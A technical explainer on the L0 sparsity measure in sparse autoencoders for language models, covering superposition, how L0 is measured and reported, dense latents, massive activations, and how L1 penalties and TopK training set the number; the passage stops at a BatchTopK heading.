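# L0 sparsity in sparse autoencoders: what the average number of active features means and when it is too high or too low

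## Sparse autoencoders and why they are kept sparse

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. For each token of text (a word or piece of a word), the SAE rewrites that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long list learned during training. L0 is the average number of directions it uses per token.

The method in its present form comes from two papers. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a report from the AI company Anthropic, applied it to a very small one-layer language model. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied it to Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small multi-layer models. Both papers drew on an earlier interim report by Lee Sharkey and colleagues, and on sparse dictionary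 learning, which dates from the 1990s.

### Activations, neurons and features

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector. The layer that Bricken and colleagues studied produces 512 numbers per token. Cunningham and colleagues mostly worked on the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. In Pythia-410M, the residual stream has 1,024 numbers per token.

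Each number in the 512-number layer is the output of one neuron, but interpreting the vector neuron by neuron mostly fails because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in their model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In an older example, one neuron in the vision model Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons like these are called polysemantic, and units that respond to only one concept are called monosemantic.

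*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) sets out the account of how models represent concepts that SAEs rely on. The account is based on the linear representation hypothesis: a model represents each concept, or feature, as a direction in activation space, and a token's activation vector is a weighted sum of the directions for the features present.

x ≈ a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + a₃g₃ + …

Here x is the activation vector, g₁ is the direction for feature 1, and a₁ is how strongly feature 1 is present. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, which represent single words as vectors: "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Only the step from features to vector has to be linear, so the features can be complicated functions of the text.

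A feature is harder to define. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but that would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". They also considered counting only concepts that humans understand, but that would exclude anything a model has found and people have not. They settled loosely on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular. This matters for L0 because the idea of a correct number of active latents assumes that a definite number of features is present on a token. Bricken and colleagues conceded that, in some versions of the theory, the correct number of features may not be well defined.

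### Superposition

An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Superposition is the hypothesis that neural networks use these almost perpendicular directions to store more features than they have dimensions, with some overlap between the directions.

The price shows up when something tries to read a feature back. Take directions of length 1 and measure how far x extends along g₁. The result is

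a₁ + (g₁·g₂)a₂ + (g₁·g₃)a₃ + …

where g₁·g₂ is the overlap between two directions. Everything after a₁ is interference. A feature that is absent from the token contributes nothing to it, so the interference stays small as long as few features are present together.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this trade-off in a toy network trained to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were almost always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

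The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Two features, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, are stored in a single number h, the first feature minus the second. A positive h means the first feature is present, and a negative h means the second is. This fails only when both are present, because they cancel and h is 0, the same as when neither is present. At p = 0.01 that happens on one input in 10,000, and a decoder that treats positive and negative values separately recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature. A purely linear decoder recovers at most 50%, however rare the features are.

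The survey also gives an example in which information is lost permanently. Three directions in a plane, at 120° to one another, can represent three features perfectly if only one is present at a time. If all three are present equally, their vectors sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that input from an empty one. Whether the information survives therefore depends on how many features are active at once, regardless of how an SAE is later trained.

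Superposition explains polysemantic neurons, but they can also arise without it. Shi and colleagues point out that two perpendicular features at 45° to the neurons make both neurons respond to both features, even though the features do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons still mixed concepts. They explain this with one on-off neuron and four equally likely features that never occur together, each with a different correct next token. The prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.82) if the neuron fires for only one feature and ln 2 (about 0.69) if it fires for two, so training on prediction favours the mixed neuron. That result persuaded the Anthropic group to stop trying to build models with neurons that each represent one concept and to decompose trained models instead.

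### The encoder and the decoder

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of the vector. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, with the symbols renamed slightly:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

- x is the activation vector, with n entries.
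- z is the code, with m entries. Each entry is the value of one latent, that is, one hidden unit of the SAE. The number m is the SAE's width.
- W_enc is a matrix with one row per latent. Each row is a template, and the latent's value is high when x matches it.
- b_enc holds one offset per latent. A negative offset acts as a threshold that the match has to exceed.
- ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, which is how a latent comes to be exactly off.
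- W_dec is a matrix with one column per latent. The column dᵢ, of length 1, is the direction that latent i adds to the sum. The columns together are the dictionary.
- b_dec is a fixed vector, subtracted at the start and added back at the end.
- x̂ is the rebuilt activation vector.

The decoder computes x̂ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, which is the form activations take under the linear representation hypothesis. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to reduce the reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between x and x̂. At the same time, a penalty or a hard limit keeps the number of nonzero latents low.

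Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activation vectors and tried widths from 512, equal to the number of neurons, to 131,072, which is 256 times as many. They did most of their analysis at 4,096. Cunningham and colleagues used one matrix as both encoder and decoder. Bricken and colleagues used separate matrices because, in their trained SAEs, latents with similar decoder directions had encoder directions that were further apart, which reduces confusion between those latents.

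An SAE is a deliberately weak tool for finding sparse codes. Finding the sparsest code for a given vector exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general, but there are better approximations than a single matrix multiplication. Bricken and colleagues chose not to use them, partly because of scale and partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the language model itself cannot use.

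### Latents are not features

Both 2023 papers use "feature" for the hidden units of the SAE as well as for the concepts in the language model. To avoid confusion, it helps to call the hidden units "latents" and keep "feature" for something the language model represents. We can list all of an SAE's latents, but we have no such list of the language model's features.

Cunningham and colleagues use separate symbols for the unknown directions in the network and the learned directions in the dictionary, and they hope that every network direction will have a dictionary direction close to it. The training objective never tests this. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, makes the same point about the objective in general use today. That objective rewards good reconstruction and sparse codes, and showing that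 the latents match any real structure requires separate evidence.

Even a quite specific latent can match a feature only loosely. Bricken and colleagues examined a latent for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of their training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is nonzero and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Yet the latent stays at zero on several occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different Arabic latent is active. Cunningham and colleagues found at least three latents for apostrophes, each for different contexts. The number of active latents on a token is therefore at best a rough guide to the number of features present.

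### The definition of L0

L0 is the expected number of nonzero latents:

L0 = E[‖z(x)‖₀], where ‖z‖₀ is the number of entries of z that are not zero

E is the average over activation vectors x, in practice over a large sample of tokens. ‖z‖₀ counts the nonzero entries of z regardless of their size, so if z is (0, 2.1, 0, 0.3, 0), then ‖z‖₀ is 2.

The name L0 comes from a family of measures of vector size called norms, but ‖z‖₀ is not strictly a norm. Doubling every entry of z would double a true norm, but it does not change the number of nonzero entries, which is what ‖z‖₀ counts.

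L0 is hard to train on directly because it counts active latents regardless of how large their values are. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each parameter according to how a tiny change in it would affect the loss. If a latent's value shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2, the count does not change. It drops by one only when the value reaches exactly zero. The slope of the count is therefore zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the jump, so gradient descent cannot use it to lower the count. SAE designers instead train on a substitute, such as a penalty on the sum of the latent values, or build a cap on the count into the encoder.

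### Why impose sparsity at all

For an SAE with 4,096 latents on a 512-dimensional layer, reconstructing a token's activation vector exactly means solving 512 equations with 4,096 unknowns. If the dictionary spans the space and nothing limits the number of active latents, a vector generally has infinitely many exact codes. The choice of dictionary is equally unconstrained, which is the more serious problem because researchers want to interpret its directions.

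Two dimensions are enough to show it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives the argument in words, and numbers make it concrete. Suppose a model has two features, whose true directions are the horizontal and vertical axes. A rival dictionary uses the same two axes turned by 45°. Both rebuild every point in the plane exactly, with these coefficients:

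| Point | True axes | Axes turned by 45° |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 4) | 3 and 4 | 4.95 and 0.71 |
| (3, 0) | 3 and 0 | 2.12 and −2.12 |
| (0, 4) | 0 and 4 | 2.83 and 2.83 |

If all the data look like (3, 4), with both features present, neither reconstruction error nor sparsity favours the true axes. Each dictionary has zero error and two nonzero coefficients per point, and so does a dictionary rotated by almost any other angle. An SAE trained on such data would learn directions that depend on its random starting point, so trying to name them would be a waste of time.

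Data like (3, 0) and (0, 4) are different. The true axes need one coefficient per point and the turned axes need two. Only quarter turns, which swap the axes or flip their signs, keep the count at one. A preference for fewer nonzero coefficients now picks out the true directions, even though reconstruction error still cannot tell the dictionaries apart. (A ReLU latent cannot take the value −2.12. Giving each dictionary the opposite directions as extra latents solves this and leaves the counts unchanged.)

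The preference for the true axes is weaker when the data are less sparse, that is, when the two features occur together more often. If both are present on a share q of the points, in varying proportions, and exactly one is present on the rest, the true axes have an L0 of 1 + q and a rotated pair of axes has an L0 of about 2. At q = 0.1, that is 1.1 against 2. At q = 0.9, it is 1.9 against 2, and a little noise could hide the difference.

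Sparsity still leaves some ambiguity. The order of the latents is arbitrary, and so is their scale unless the length of the decoder directions is fixed. Zhao adds that if two features always occur together, no method that learns from reconstruction alone can reliably separate them. In a two-dimensional example where every point has equal amounts of both features, a single diagonal direction reconstructs the data as well as the two true directions, and the sparser solution is wrong. Some theorems guarantee a unique dictionary, but only under conditions on how much the directions overlap and how many are active at once.

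This argument shows that a code should be sparse, but not how sparse. Zhao sketches the trade-off as a curve without numbers. With too little sparsity the latents mix features, and with too much the SAE discards information. Bricken and colleagues tried to locate the best point with a single score, the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data together. They abandoned the score because runs with an average L0 in the hundreds could score better than sparser runs, and because it did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. They returned to inspecting latents by hand and watching several rough indicators at once.

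A few L0 values are clearly too high for a given layer. In 512 dimensions, 512 independent directions can rebuild any vector, so an SAE with 2,000 active latents there would have lost the constraint that makes the two-dimensional example work. Most reported values are harder to judge. An L0 of 200 is far too high if a typical token has 20 features and too low if it has 500, and for a real language model nobody knows which is closer. It is therefore unclear what an average of 20, 200 or 2,000 active latents implies about whether a human could make sense of them.

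## Measuring the average number of active latents

A short program can compute L0 by running a trained SAE on a sample of text and averaging the number of active latents per token. The result depends on which text and tokens are in the sample. Because L0 is an average, two SAEs can both have an L0 of 100 but spread that activity over their latents in very different ways.

### The procedure

1. Choose a sample of text, preferably text that was not in the SAE's training data.
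2. Run the language model on it and record the activation vector for every token at the layer the SAE was built for.
3. Drop the tokens that should not count. These are padding (filler that brings all texts in a batch to the same length) and usually special tokens, such as the marker at the start of each text.
4. Prepare the vectors in the same way as during training.
5. Run the encoder and count the nonzero latents for each token.
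6. Average the counts over all remaining tokens.

Step 4 is easy to overlook. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) rescaled every activation vector to the same length before training. Feeding their SAEs longer, unscaled vectors would usually push more latents past their thresholds and raise L0.

Bookkeeping errors directly change the measured average. Delisle and Tan (2026) disclose in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that their original code counted active latents over 106,496 activation vectors but divided by 100,000, which would give 68 active latents per token for an SAE that has 64. They corrected the affected values.

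Sampling error is a smaller worry. If the number of active latents has a standard deviation of 30 across tokens, an L0 averaged over 10,000 independent tokens has a standard error of about 0.3. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real error is somewhat larger.

### Choices that change the result

Latents activate on particular content, so L0 depends on what the sample contains. The Arabic-script latent that Bricken and colleagues found adds almost nothing to L0 on English web pages, but it could add nearly 1 on an Arabic newspaper. If an SAE averages 60 active latents on English prose and 90 on computer code, a sample with 10% code gives an L0 of 63, and one with 50% code gives 75.

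Researchers use different text. Delisle and Tan's main experiments use Wikipedia articles, and Chaudhry and colleagues use the Pile, a large mixed collection. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) measured firing in their own SAEs on 100 million tokens of web pages. A difference of a few latents between two papers may therefore come from the text.

Special tokens can have a disproportionate effect on L0 because the activation vector at the start of a text is often far larger than the others. Suppose the start marker activates 2,000 latents and every other token activates 50. In texts of 128 tokens, L0 is 65 with the marker and 50 without it. In texts of 1,024 tokens, the marker raises L0 only to 52. Reports of L0 should therefore include the length of the texts and how the marker was treated.

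In a TopK SAE, k is an upper limit on L0. The SAE keeps the k largest latent values on each token and sets the rest to zero, but fewer than k latents may have positive values to begin with. When Delisle and Tan added a very strong penalty on latent values to a TopK SAE with k = 64, its measured L0 fell to 8.4.

BatchTopK SAEs let the number of active latents vary from token to token but keep its average over each training batch at k. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this rule, so L0 can differ from k on new text. Delisle and Tan targeted an L0 of 64 with five types of SAE on GPT-2. The three with a hard limit or a calibrated threshold had L0s between 63.0 and 65.1, while the two that depended on tuning a penalty had L0s of 49.2 and 56.7.

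Finally, an L0 value should be reported with its unit. *Latent Terms* (2026), a paper on document-search models, notes that SAEs for interpreting language models work on the activations of single tokens. For an SAE trained on one vector per document, L0 would be a count per document, which is not comparable to a count per token. A 100-token document with 50 active latents on each token might involve the same 50 latents throughout or as many as 5,000 different ones. In image models the unit is often a patch, a small square of the picture. Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs on patches from the image model DINOv2, so L0 for those SAEs is a count per patch.

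### L0 as a sum of firing frequencies

The procedure above counts the active latents on each token and then averages over tokens. Counting the other way round, latent by latent, gives the same answer. Here is a toy case with four tokens and four latents:

| Token | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Active latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The | on | off | off | off | 1 |
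| Paris | on | on | off | on | 3 |
| train | on | on | on | off | 3 |
| left | on | off | off | off | 1 |
| Firing frequency | 100% | 50% | 25% | 25% | |

The average of the last column is 8/4 = 2. The firing frequencies also add up to 2, since 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.

To see why this always holds, write 1(zᵢ ≠ 0) for a quantity that is 1 when latent i is active and 0 when it is not. Then

L0 = E[Σᵢ 1(zᵢ ≠ 0)] = Σᵢ E[1(zᵢ ≠ 0)] = Σᵢ pᵢ

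where pᵢ is the firing frequency of latent i. The middle step uses the fact that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. It holds even if the latents tend to fire together, so the identity needs no assumption about how they are related.

The average firing frequency is therefore L0 divided by the width. An SAE with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 100 has an average firing frequency of 100/32,768, or 0.31%. Doubling the width at the same L0 halves this frequency.

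Suppose that forty of the 32,768 latents each fire on half of all tokens. Together they contribute 40 × 0.5 = 20 of the 100 active latents on an average token. So 0.12% of the dictionary accounts for a fifth of L0, and the other 32,728 latents each fire on an average of 0.24% of tokens.

The identity also limits how many latents can fire often. At an L0 of 100, at most 200 latents can fire on at least half of all tokens, and at most 1,000 can fire on at least a tenth.

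### Equal L0, different dictionaries

An L0 of 100 at a width of 32,768 could mean that every latent fires on 0.31% of tokens, or that 100 latents are always on and the other 32,668 never fire. In the second case, the SAE is not sparse in any useful sense. It compresses every activation vector into the values of the same 100 latents, whose directions could be rotated freely, like the axes in the two-dimensional example, without changing L0 or the reconstruction.

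Real SAEs fall between these extremes, but they do differ at equal L0. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, compared three kinds of SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, all with an L0 of 32. One was an ordinary TopK SAE. Their own gradient SAE also keeps k latents, but it chooses them partly by their estimated effect on the language model's prediction loss. The third kind, an end-to-end SAE, learns to preserve the language model's output instead of its activation vector. The median firing frequencies were:

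| SAE | Median firing frequency at L0 = 32 |
| --- | --- |
| Gradient SAE | 0.24% |
| TopK | 0.43% |
| End-to-end | 1.10% |

The gradient SAE had the lowest median firing frequency and fewer latents firing on more than 1% of tokens, but more latents firing on over 10% of tokens. L0 does not reflect that the SAE's typical latent was more specific, or that a few latents that fired very often accounted for a larger share of activations.

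The medians come from a sample of latents that cannot be typical of a whole dictionary of 15,360 latents, the number Olmo and colleagues used in other comparisons. The firing frequencies of all the latents in a dictionary sum to its L0. If half of 15,360 latents fired on at least 1.10% of tokens, they alone would contribute at least 84 to the L0, but the SAE's L0 was 32. I trust the order of the three medians more than their values.

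 The raters in the same study judged the gradient and TopK latents about equally interpretable and the end-to-end latents slightly less so.

Chaudhry and colleagues measured how unevenly latents share the activity. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M and compared TopK with their own design, which combines two penalties on latent values and adjusts one of them for each latent during training. Near an L0 of 128, averaged over several training runs, they found:

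| Measure | TopK | Their design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of activity from the busiest 10% of latents | 86.1% | 48.2% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.903 | 0.670 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.755 | 0.899 |
| Dead latents | 12.0% | 3.1% |
| Variance explained | 90.4% | 85.4% |

They call the first measure "activation mass", but their formula uses firing frequencies and ignores the size of the activations, so it measures a share of L0. In the TopK SAE, about 410 latents make up 110 of the 128 latents active on an average token, so they fire on about 27% of tokens on average. The remaining 3,686 latents fire on about 0.5% on average.

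The Gini coefficient is 0 when all latents fire equally often and close to 1 when a few account for nearly all the firing. Normalised entropy is 1 when all latents fire equally often and falls as firing becomes concentrated in fewer of them. A normalised entropy of 0.755 is equivalent to about 530 latents firing equally often, and 0.899 is equivalent to about 1,770.

The more even dictionary may not be the better one. Concepts in language vary greatly in frequency, as Chaudhry and colleagues acknowledge, so an SAE that captured them perfectly would still have a high Gini coefficient. They did not test whether people could interpret the latents. Their TopK baseline also lacked the extra loss term normally included to prevent dead latents, which probably makes it look worse than a standard TopK SAE. They attribute the evenness to a heavier penalty on frequently active latents, but their formula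 gives those latents a lighter penalty. The results do show that L0 can stay at 128 while the concentration of activity among latents changes a great deal.

### Dense latents

Latents that fire on a large share of tokens contribute disproportionately to L0 and are hard to interpret from the text they fire on. A latent that fires on 40% of all tokens usually has no obvious description, unlike a latent for Arabic script. Researchers have disagreed about whether these dense latents are a by-product of training or reflect something the language model represents, and some have added penalties to remove them.

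Sun and colleagues call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens, and they argue that many dense latents represent real features. They mainly studied Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. For each layer of the 2-billion-parameter model, they used SAEs with about 16,000 latents.

Their main experiment tested whether dense latents come back after the subspace they span is removed. They trained an SAE on layer 25, the last layer, and found the subspace spanned by its dense latents. They then removed that subspace from the activations and trained a new SAE on the result. As a control, they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. The new SAE had almost no dense latents when the dense subspace was removed, but many in the control. The result was the same at widths of 16,384 and 32,768. Longer training did not eliminate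 dense latents either, as their number levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

So something in the activation vectors causes dense latents to form. The experiment does not show that the language model uses it, or that each dense latent matches one feature.

Sun and colleagues also found that dense latents tend to come in antipodal pairs, two latents with nearly opposite directions. For each pair of latents, they multiplied the cosine similarity of the encoder directions by that of the decoder directions. A latent's score was its highest product with any other latent. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Near-duplicates would also score highly, but they checked that these pairs were opposites. The pattern held for GPT-2 and Gemma 2, and for two types of SAE.

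A latent's value cannot be negative, so a quantity that can take either sign needs a pair of latents. In the earlier example, if the forty latents that fire on half of all tokens form twenty such pairs, with one member of each pair active at a time, they add exactly 20 to the count on every token. Those 20 active latents represent twenty quantities that are always present, and the other 80 active latents vary with the content.

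Sun and colleagues sorted dense latents into six classes:

| Class | What the latents track | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size |
| Context-binding | The topic under discussion, which differs between texts | Adding the direction moves the model's continuation towards that topic |
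| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the choice of next token | Removing some of them changes how uncertain the model's predictions are |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens most affected start with the same letter |
| Meaningful-word | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Word class predicts firing with a score of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance |
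| Principal component | The direction along which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

Some dense latents are plausibly dense by nature. Every token has a position, and tracking how long the current sentence has been running helps a model predict full stops. The alphabet latents are dense only at the last layer, where 21 of them make up 20% of the dense latents. That implies about 105 dense latents in total, which together must contribute more than 10 to that SAE's L0. The share of dense latents is fairly stable across the middle layers and rises in the last two, so SAEs at different depths can have the same L0 but differ in how much of it comes from dense latents.

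Context-binding latents are the hardest to interpret. One pair at layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such directions and asked a second language model which member of the pair the continuation resembled. For the 11 best pairs, the second model found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the example passages came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The pairs may track whichever topic is current, in which case no fixed description would fit them. Sun and colleagues could not rule out that the pairs instead represent some very abstract property.

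The six classes cover less than half of the dense latents. Some of the rest may be noisy sums of sparse features, as Sun and colleagues suggest. Even the real signals may not correspond to single latents. Dense features often occur together, so an SAE can learn rotated versions of them with little loss of sparsity.

### Massive activations

The principal-component class suggests another possible source of active latents. In many language models, a few entries of the activation vector are enormous on a few tokens, often including the first. Researchers call these massive activations and link them to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of the model's attention regardless of their meaning. Delisle and Tan studied ten language models and found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lay along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1).

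An SAE can rebuild this component in many ways. Suppose the activation vector is a·v, where v is the PC1 direction and a is a positive number. One latent with direction v and value a can reconstruct it, but so can two latents whose directions are tilted 60° from v on opposite sides. If each has value a, their parts perpendicular to v cancel and their parts along v add up to a·v. Any other angle below 90° also works with suitable values, and the latents can tilt toward any direction perpendicular to v.

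The single latent has an L0 of 1 and the pair has an L0 of 2. The training objective of a TopK SAE with k = 64 does not favor the single latent, because both options fit within the limit and have zero error. Delisle and Tan found that on tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents were at least slightly aligned with PC1. These tokens have the same L0 as any other, but nearly all of their active latents are used to reconstruct one large component.

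These latents also depend on the random starting point of training. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the language model's predictions worsened when they removed each one. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no close match in a second SAE trained from a different starting point, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Removing one member of a cancelling set leaves the sideways parts of the others uncancelled, which helps explain why such arbitrary latents look so important.

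A penalty on the size of latent values changes this, since the pair in the example needs a total value of 2a and the single latent needs only a. Adding such a penalty to the GPT-2 SAEs raised the share of top-50 latents that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%. L0 only fell from 64.00 to 63.47, and the reconstruction error outside PC1 barely changed. These two measures are too similar to distinguish the two sets of SAEs, but only the set with the penalty gives repeatable results about which latents matter most.

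Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to remove the PC1 component before training and add it back after reconstruction. In the affected models, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 latents then recurred. At the same k, error outside PC1 fell by 0.8% to 33.9% across the models. This comparison slightly favors their method, because L0 doesn't count the PC1 component, which is an extra number. When they reduced k to 63 to compensate, four models they checked kept 68% to 99.4% of the improvement.

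This work qualifies the case for dense latents but does not overturn it. Sun and colleagues' retraining test cannot distinguish a signal that the model uses on most tokens from a few huge values that dominate the variance, because deleting either would remove the latents that reconstruct it. But the two sets of latents have limited overlap. In Llama-3.1-8B, the arbitrary PC1 latents fire almost only on the first token of a text, so they are not dense. In Gemma 2 2B, the model behind the six classes, 87% of Delisle and Tan's top 50 latents recurred, compared with 58% of the whole dictionary. It was one of three models out of ten in which the top latents recurred at least as often as the dictionary as a whole. However, Delisle and Tan measured Gemma's middle layer, while the retraining test used its last layer.

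The evidence for the position, alphabet and word-class latents does not depend on PC1, but the principal-component pairs are doubtful. In models such as Qwen-2.5-7B, where PC1 holds 99.9% of the variance, it makes sense to check a dense latent's alignment with PC1 before interpreting it. Dropping the first token does not always reduce PC1's dominance. It cuts PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but leaves it at 99.7% in Qwen.

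### What to report with the mean

Two SAEs can have the same mean number of active latents even if one has 90 to 110 active on nearly every token and the other ranges from 10 to 400. Chaudhry and colleagues record the standard deviation and the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for all their measures, which is enough to distinguish these cases and to reveal a few extreme tokens. For a TopK SAE, the spread across tokens is close to zero by design, so it reveals little about whether some tokens contain more features than others.

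A histogram of firing frequencies shows how L0 is distributed across the latents. It needs a logarithmic scale, because frequencies can range from less than one in a million to more than one in two, and a linear scale would put almost every latent in the first bar. Reporting how much of L0 comes from dense latents, those with frequencies above 10%, is also useful. "L0 of 100, of which 20 from dense latents" is more informative than the 100 alone and requires no extra measurement.

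The share of dead latents should be reported with the sample size, because a latent that fires once in a million tokens has a 98% chance of not firing in 20,000 tokens but is almost certain to fire in 10 million. Olmo and colleagues counted a latent as dead after five batches without firing, and found that 43% of their TopK latents were dead at an L0 of 32. Chaudhry and colleagues used a window of 10,000 training steps, which covers tens of millions of tokens, so the two papers' percentages are not comparable.

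Dead latents also make an SAE's width overstate how many latents it uses. Chaudhry and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B, again without the usual protection against dead latents, and 80.3% of them were dead at an L0 of 127.8. Dividing L0 by the full width gives an average firing frequency of 0.1%, while dividing by the roughly 25,800 latents that ever fired gives 0.5%.

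## How training sets the number

Training controls L0 through either a penalty or a hard limit. A penalty increases the loss when latents are active, but the L0 that results from a given penalty strength depends on training, which is why Delisle and Tan's penalty-tuned SAEs missed their target L0. A hard limit sets L0 directly, so training determines only which latents are active.

All the methods start from the same pre-activation uᵢ for each latent, which is the latent's match with the activation vector plus the latent's offset. They differ in which pre-activations they set to zero and in how training moves that cutoff.

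### The L1 penalty

Bricken and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues both trained their SAEs with an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the latent values to the loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty. ReLU keeps every positive pre-activation, and the penalty pushes each active latent down with a constant strength of λ, whatever its value. This gives gradient descent a slope to follow, which the count of active latents does not. Because ReLU is flat where a latent is zero, the latent gets no gradient there from either term of the loss. A latent that is off on every token therefore stops learning.

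Nobody can read L0 off λ in advance. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs with 128 latents on a toy network that represents 22 features in 8 dimensions:

| λ | L0 |
| --- | --- |
| 0.003 | 14.7 |
| 0.01 | 10.7 |
| 0.03 | 7.9 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 |

Raising λ 33-fold cut L0 by a factor of 3.3. Each of the network's 22 features is present on 5% of inputs, so an average input contains about 1.1 features. Even with the strongest penalty, the average number of active latents was about four times that.

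The penalty also distorts the values of the latents that survive it. Suppose an activation vector contains a single feature of strength a, and the dictionary has a latent with exactly the right direction. The loss for that latent's value z is

(a − z)² + λz

The slope of the loss is zero at z = a − λ/2. If a is below λ/2, the best value is z = 0. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 2 gets a value of 1.8, one of strength 0.5 gets 0.3, and one of strength 0.15 gets 0. So λ/2, here 0.2, is both the cutoff and the amount subtracted from every feature above it. This subtraction is called shrinkage, and weak features lose the largest share of their value to it. A feature of strength 0.5 loses 40%, while one of strength 2 loses 10%. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that shrinkage happens even when the SAE has picked the correct latents.

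Bal measured the effect with a test from *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). He kept the same latents active on 5,000 held-out vectors and refitted only their values, for reconstruction alone. In an L1 SAE with an L0 of 4.2, the values rose by 22.5% on average and the error fell by 91.2%. In a TopK SAE with no L1 penalty and an L0 of 4, the error fell by 64.8% but the average value changed by only 0.05%, so the original values were imprecise but not biased in one direction.

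ReLU adds to the problem, as Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jumping Ahead*. When a feature is absent, interference from other features often leaves its latent's pre-activation slightly above zero, which makes the latent active under ReLU. Lowering the offset removes these false positives but also reduces the genuine activations. If interference reaches 0.3, an offset low enough to remove it reduces a genuine activation of 2 to 1.7. Gated SAEs, an earlier design, separate whether a latent is active from the estimate of its value, but the original version still used an L1 penalty in training.

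Unless it is constrained, training could also shrink the penalty almost to zero without switching off any latents. Dividing a latent's value by 100 and multiplying the length of its decoder direction by 100 leaves the product zᵢdᵢ unchanged. The reconstruction and L0 stay the same, but that latent's contribution to the penalty falls by 99%. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by holding every decoder direction at length 1. In 2024, Tom Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic instead weighted each value by the length of its direction, which makes the penalty λ Σ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖. Rescaling doesn't change that sum, so the directions can have any length.

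### TopK

Gao and colleagues, working at OpenAI, dropped the penalty. They revived a design from 2013, the k-sparse autoencoder, which keeps only the k largest pre-activations on each token. The loss is the reconstruction error alone:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec))

L = ‖x − x̂‖²

In a TopK SAE, L0 is set before training by choosing k. A k of 32 almost always means 32 active latents per token, on any model and at any width. The loss has no penalty on activation size, which removes shrinkage and the incentive to rescale activations. k is normally fixed for the whole run, although some later designs train one SAE for several sparsity budgets.

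On each token, only the k highest-ranked latents receive a gradient. A latent that never ranks high enough never gets one, and without countermeasures Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die. To prevent this, they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent's encoder weights initially match its decoder direction. They also added an auxiliary loss that trains a set of dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the main reconstruction, which gives them a gradient without adding to the k active latents. In their largest SAE, with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4, only 7% were dead.

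The weakness of TopK is that it gives every token the same number of latents. If a token needs fewer than k, the SAE still fills the spare places, as it did on Delisle and Tan's massive-activation tokens. If a token needs more, the SAE has to leave something out. An L0 of 64 in a TopK SAE is therefore just the chosen value of k and doesn't measure how many features the tokens contain.

### BatchTopK

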